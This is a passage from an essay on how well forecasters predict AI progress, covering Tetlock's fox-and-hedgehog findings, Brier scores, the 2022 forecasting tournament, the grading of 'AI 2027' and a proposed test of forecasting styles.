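| Slowdown after two doublings | 25% | December 2027 |
| Doublings every seven months | 25% | April 2028 |
| Progress stalls | 10% | Not by the end of 2028 |

That gives a 65% chance by the end of 2027 and a 90% chance by the end of 2028. The single trend gives only one date, so anyone using it has to add the uncertainty separately. But a fox who listed only reasons for delay would be as one-sided as a hedgehog, because some of the extra cues could favour an earlier date. For example, doublings could get shorter if AI has begun to speed up AI research.

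She would also have to avoid counting one cue several times. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives 4 to 4.5. All three are readings of much the same trend, so they help to establish its slope but give no independent evidence that it will continue.

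### From the forecaster to the theory

Tetlock's result is not a good reason to reject the theory of whichever of these people seems most attached to one idea. Suppose 100 forecasters are divided equally among ten incompatible theories of AI, one of which is true. All 100 are hedgehogs, and 90 are wrong. Someone who meets one of them and knows nothing else should give that person's theory a 10% chance, however confident the person sounds. But the ten who are right are hedgehogs too, so knowing that someone is a hedgehog doesn't help in deciding which theory to reject.

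Evidence for or against either theory has to come from its predictions. *AI 2027* implies that progress should speed up as AI does more of the research, and *AI as Normal Technology* implies that the use of AI should lag far behind its abilities. Researchers can check both predictions over the next few years. Tetlock's questionnaire has no bearing on what they will find, but his result gives a reason to doubt forecasters who are 95% sure of either theory now, particularly if they can't say what observation would make them less sure.

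Combining theories does not protect a forecaster from an error the theories share. Every date in the time-horizon example starts from one of METR's measurements, either 12 hours or 16. Suppose METR's tasks overstate the length of job AI can handle in an ordinary workplace by a factor of four. Every trend would then need two more doublings to reach a month of such work, which would take eight more months at the faster rate and fourteen at the slower. No choice of weights would reveal this mistake, so the forecaster would have to compare the tests with real work.

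## Scored forecasts over long horizons and about AI

Tetlock's comparison of foxes and hedgehogs comes from political questions that mostly resolved within five years. Many forecasts about AI cover longer periods, and the technology has few close precedents. But in his 2005 data, experts who did better on short-term questions also tended to do better on long-term ones. Their calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with their calibration on long-term questions, and the correlation for discrimination was 0.44. An expert whose calibration was one standard deviation better than average over a year or two would, on average, be about half a standard deviation better over three to five years.

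These correlations concern forecasters' accuracy, whatever its cause. Good forecasters could stay good over 25 years even if foxes lost their lead over hedgehogs, for example because knowledge of the subject came to matter more than style. Testing whether the lead lasts would require measuring forecasters' style and scoring their forecasts 25 years later.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

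In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups to forecast up to 25 years ahead, and he and colleagues scored the answers after the last ones came due in 2022. In both years he named 21 countries or groups that could plausibly acquire nuclear weapons and asked how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible changes to national borders, through secession, war or negotiation.

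Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance. The questions fell between the impossible, such as naming the American president 25 years ahead, and the trivial, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear weapon. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea held its first test in 2006. Nine of the 40 borders he asked about changed.

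Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of them counted as nuclear experts because they had made the subject a large part of their careers, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. The rest were well-educated people from other fields. Respondents spent about a minute on each country and could give probabilities only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all the answers were zero.

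The table gives their average Brier scores. The "base rate" column shows the score for assigning every case a probability equal to the frequency of change that later occurred, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Questions | Always "no change" | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
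| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts and non-experts both beat the two benchmarks on nuclear proliferation and on borders, over 10 and 25 years. Nuclear experts also beat non-experts, mainly through better discrimination. On the 25-year questions, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. Experts on borders did no better than non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues think the most likely reason is that scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands why states break up.

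The nuclear result depends on only three countries, two of which appeared in both years' questions. A person who had followed South Asia and North Korea closely could have got all three right without any special ability to forecast 25 years ahead. Still, the result is better evidence than the anecdotes that both sides of the argument had used before.

The follow-up is the longest record from Tetlock's project, but it can't settle the argument over foxes and hedgehogs because it did not measure forecasting style. Tetlock and colleagues explain that they lacked the resources for the main study's questionnaires. In 1997 they asked only for opinions about nuclear deterrence and whether power politics was ending.

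One forecaster's explanation from 1997 hints at the method behind the forecasts. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and expected nationalism to outweigh sanctions in South Asia and North Korea. Foxes tend to weigh opposing forces in this way. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that four questions could reproduce most of the experts' success: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence threatened, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could change its mind. Adding up the answers means using a few cues with crude weights, much as Dawes recommended, and a hedgehog could do that too.

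### Why "no change" scores well

A forecaster who always says 0% is hard to beat when change is rare. For an event with probability p, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which equals p when f is zero. Any other forecast beats zero only if f is less than twice p. About 2% of the five-year nuclear cases ended in change, so someone who gave every country the same probability would have had to stay below 4% to beat "no change". The lowest figure above zero on Tetlock's scale was 10%, so forecasters could beat "no change" only by reserving their higher numbers for the right countries. The non-experts did not manage this on those questions.

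Knowing a small risk exactly barely improves a forecaster's score. If she correctly forecasts a 2% risk, she improves on a forecast of zero by an average of only 0.0004, the square of the probability. For decades, her score may be almost the same as the score of someone who denies the risk altogether.

The forecasts of nuclear war show how much scores can depend on one event. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. People who considered deterrence robust also scored better than people who considered it fragile, but anyone who gave a lower probability, for whatever reason, would have benefited too. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, averaging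 0.85 against 0.73 for the others (lower is better).

When the rate of change shifts, the ranking of forecasters can turn over too. Suppose that some kind of upheaval strikes 2% of countries in each period and that the rate then rises to 20%. Three forecasters each give every country the same probability and never revise it:

| Forecast for every country | Expected score at a rate of 2% | Expected score at a rate of 20% |
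|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.200 |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.192 |
| 10% | 0.026 | 0.170 |

When the quiet period ends, the third forecaster goes from last place to first without having learned anything, and the exaggeration that had looked like poor judgment now looks like foresight.

Careful reasoning about steady risks does not protect forecasters against such a shift. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. But if the risk triples after the first five years, the chance is 78%. The nuclear experts came closest to compounding a steady risk, and Tetlock and colleagues wonder whether the best forecasters in ordinary times are therefore especially likely to be wrong when risk suddenly surges.

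This matters for the 2005 result because hedgehogs predicted more change than foxes did, so some of the foxes' lead could reflect how little changed in the countries Tetlock asked about. That can't explain all of it, since foxes still led after he corrected for overestimates of change. Experts don't always expect too much change, either; the follow-up's forecasts of border changes were slightly too low on average. But adjusting old scores can't show which group would forecast better in a period when change speeds up, as many people expect it to with AI.

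### Forecasts of AI made in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

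Four of the results concerned what AI systems could do. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened:

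| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Each result was only about two to four times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. Multiplying the probabilities in each column makes the four results together about 65 times more likely, which would be strong evidence if the questions were independent. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so one mistaken belief about that would have thrown off every forecast.

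The same people who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. The superforecasters came closer on both questions because they predicted less change than the experts. They had also predicted less change in AI, where it made their forecasts less accurate than the experts'.

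Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual ones. They were perhaps slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but no more accurate than the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, on which such rules do well.

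Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. Good and bad short-term forecasters held much the same range of views, so the scores give no reason to favor either side. More outcomes are needed to tell whether the better short-term forecasters will also be better long-term ones.

### Experts on AI in 2025

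The Forecasting Research Institute asks its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for new forecasts every month. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes a panel of more than 330 specialists in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, plus 60 superforecasters.

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, already matching the median forecast for 2030.

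The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of the results noted that the set contained 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 14% would have been about two, so the experts were off by about three problems on one forecasting question. Forecasts also varied widely around the median, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

Experts and superforecasters have since revised their forecasts in the direction of these surprises. Both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Tetlock's foxes revised their views after a surprise more than his hedgehogs did. But a panel's median can move for many reasons, and it doesn't show which members revised their forecasts or how much they should have.

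A group with very different beliefs did better at forecasting benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, produced with two other groups, scored the forecasts of 421 people who had answered a survey about that year. Most had found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site about AI progress. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that the result would be extremely bad.

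| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

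Although these forecasters were sure that AI would transform the world, they erred in both directions. They overestimated public concern and one benchmark, greatly underestimated revenue, and came very close on mathematics. About a third also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it between 70% and 87% of the time on the five benchmarks, and 58% of the time on revenue. On the benchmarks, at least, their ranges were much better calibrated than those of Tetlock's experts.

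Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. Those who expected them later scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This agrees with Tetlock's finding that experts' beliefs explained little of their accuracy. The result doesn't show whether foxes or hedgehogs forecast better, because either style can lead to an early or late date.

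### Grading "AI 2027"

The scenario *AI 2027* gives one detailed path and no probabilities for the alternatives, so it can't be given a Brier score. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, instead compared its predictions with the actual pace of events. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that the quantities it could measure had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

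| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined 15 predictions. They averaged within categories and then across them, because seven of the 15 were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. A plain average gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The prediction about METR's time horizons could count as on schedule or well behind, because the horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's forecasting model but only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error.

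The group later put the overall pace at about 75%. That figure uses more data than the earlier one, but it no longer includes the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, among them the large miss on SWE-bench.

In the scenario, the rise to superintelligence takes up 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future. After adjusting for this, it estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030 in its first grading.

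The authors graded their own predictions. They published a spreadsheet of the predictions and verdicts and reported unflattering results, but they also chose the categories and estimated some of the outcomes. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, judged one prediction more favorably. It lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 80% on SWE-bench Verified in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% at the end of September, and calls the prediction of 85% remarkably close. The authors used 74.5% for Opus 4.1. The higher figure probably comes from runs in which the model could make several attempts and submit the best.

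Flaws in the benchmark may also partly explain why forecasters overshot. Epoch AI doubted this, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5% to 10% of the problems. OpenAI has since audited 138 of the 500 problems, and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A forecast of 85% may have been closer to AI's true programming ability than the official scores suggest.

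More seriously, the graded predictions covered nine months at most, and a scenario can stay close to events for that long by extending existing trends. This scenario's distinctive claim, that AI will greatly accelerate AI research, concerns 2026 and 2027. The group estimated that this acceleration was behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

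The scenario also did not describe what each author considered most likely. Epoch AI mentions that co-author Eli Lifland had a median date for AGI of around 2031 when he discussed the subject publicly. Someone who gives a scenario a reasonable chance of coming true is not mistaken just because events run somewhat slower.

### Slow forecasts and foxes

The tournament and the scenario differ too much in timing and purpose to show that cautious, fox-like panels expected AI to advance too slowly, that a hedgehog's scenario had it advancing too fast, and that the truth lies in between. The tournament's participants made their forecasts in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and had to look almost three years ahead. The scenario was written in 2025, with knowledge of what had happened since. The tournament rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument, while the scenario was meant to make one possible future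 concrete.

The questions also differed, and the supposed pattern does not hold for those that overlapped. The survey of 421 people and *AI 2027* both overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated revenue, though *AI 2027* underestimated revenue only slightly.

None of these results compares foxes with hedgehogs. The labels describe how people reach a forecast, so a forecast of slow progress isn't evidence that someone is a fox. A hedgehog convinced that language models are a dead end will predict slow progress on every benchmark, while a fox who gives weight to rising budgets, better algorithms and past surprises may predict rapid progress.

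Superforecasters are the closest group to foxes in these data, but the Good Judgment Project selected them for accuracy, not style. They qualified by forecasting political questions that stayed open for a few months, and few things change much in that time. A habit of predicting little change would have helped them there, and it would explain why they expected less from both AI and climate technology than the experts did. Six questions are too few to establish this explanation. If it is right, a good record on political questions is weaker evidence of skill at forecasting AI than an organiser might hope.

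### A test that would decide

A researcher could settle much of this by measuring forecasters' style first and then scoring them all on the same AI questions, including some that favour each side. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools take turns nominating questions they expect the other to get wrong, and that each state in advance how much a given result would change its mind. If one school puts the chance of finding a large effect of style at 50% and the other puts it at 10%, finding that effect should make the odds favouring the first school over the second five times higher.

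The questions need to cover varied subjects. If 40 questions all depend on how fast language models improve, whichever group happens to expect faster progress will do well or badly on all 40 together. Asking about revenue, accidents, new laws, the use of AI in hospitals and the price of computing power would make the result depend less on that one expectation, and repeating the test for several years would also help.

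Everyone would complete the style questionnaire and a separate test of need for closure before seeing any forecasting questions. Because the fox scale has been unreliable, they would also write short essays for coders to rate for complexity, as Tetlock's experts did. Researchers could then compare people who scored as foxes on both measures with those who scored as hedgehogs on both.

The researcher would then assign methods at random, which Tetlock never did. Half the participants would each choose one causal theory, write it down, and derive every forecast from it. The other half would list at least five cues from different sources for each question and weight them equally. Reading a sample of their explanations would show whether they had followed instructions. With style and method separated, the possible results have different meanings:

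| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Foxes lead with either method | Style matters in itself |
| People using many cues lead, whatever their style | Method matters, and hedgehogs can learn it |
| People using one theory lead, whatever their style | Deep models suit AI better than they suited politics |
| Hedgehogs lead, but only when using one theory | Commitment helps people get more out of a theory |

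To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% level, a study needs about (2.8/r)² people. That is 64 people if the correlation with style is 0.35, as it was among Tetlock's experts, and about 970 if it is 0.09, as it was among the later volunteers. A panel the size of LEAP, with about 390 members, could detect a correlation as small as 0.14, or a difference between the two methods as small as 0.28 standard deviations, which is about half the effect of teamwork in the Good Judgment Project.

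The test should include conditional questions because Cochrane's defence of hedgehogs depends on them. A pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute has already asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict faster AI progress and its effects on society under several hypothetical conditions. As with Cochrane's policies, a condition may never come true, and if it does, nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

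Randomized trials avoid both problems. The AI Futures Project recalls one by METR in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks with AI tools than on tasks without them. METR also collected forecasts. The programmers expected the tools to cut the time by about 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning expected cuts of 38% to 39%, so the average forecast in each group got the direction of the effect wrong. Researchers can score forecasts like these, which concern the effect of an intervention, where Cochrane says theories have their advantage. Companies and governments will run many more trials of AI in schools, clinics and offices, so there should be plenty of questions to forecast.

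For every quantity with a past record, the researcher should include a simple trend line for comparison. Someone outside both camps would have to decide in advance how many years of data it uses, since that choice can shift a forecast by a year or more. In the 2022 tournament, neither the individual forecasters nor their combined forecasts beat the trend. If foxes forecast AI better than hedgehogs but both are less accurate than the trend line, organisations would do better to start from the line than to recruit foxes.

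A test like this could produce its first results in a year, but only about forecasts one year ahead. Longer forecasts can be scored only if someone is still measuring the outcome, and Open Philanthropy warns that a government agency may no longer collect reliable figures on the same quantity decades later. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. If the participants filled in a style questionnaire before those questions resolve, researchers could compare foxes and hedgehogs on forecasts made eight years ahead.
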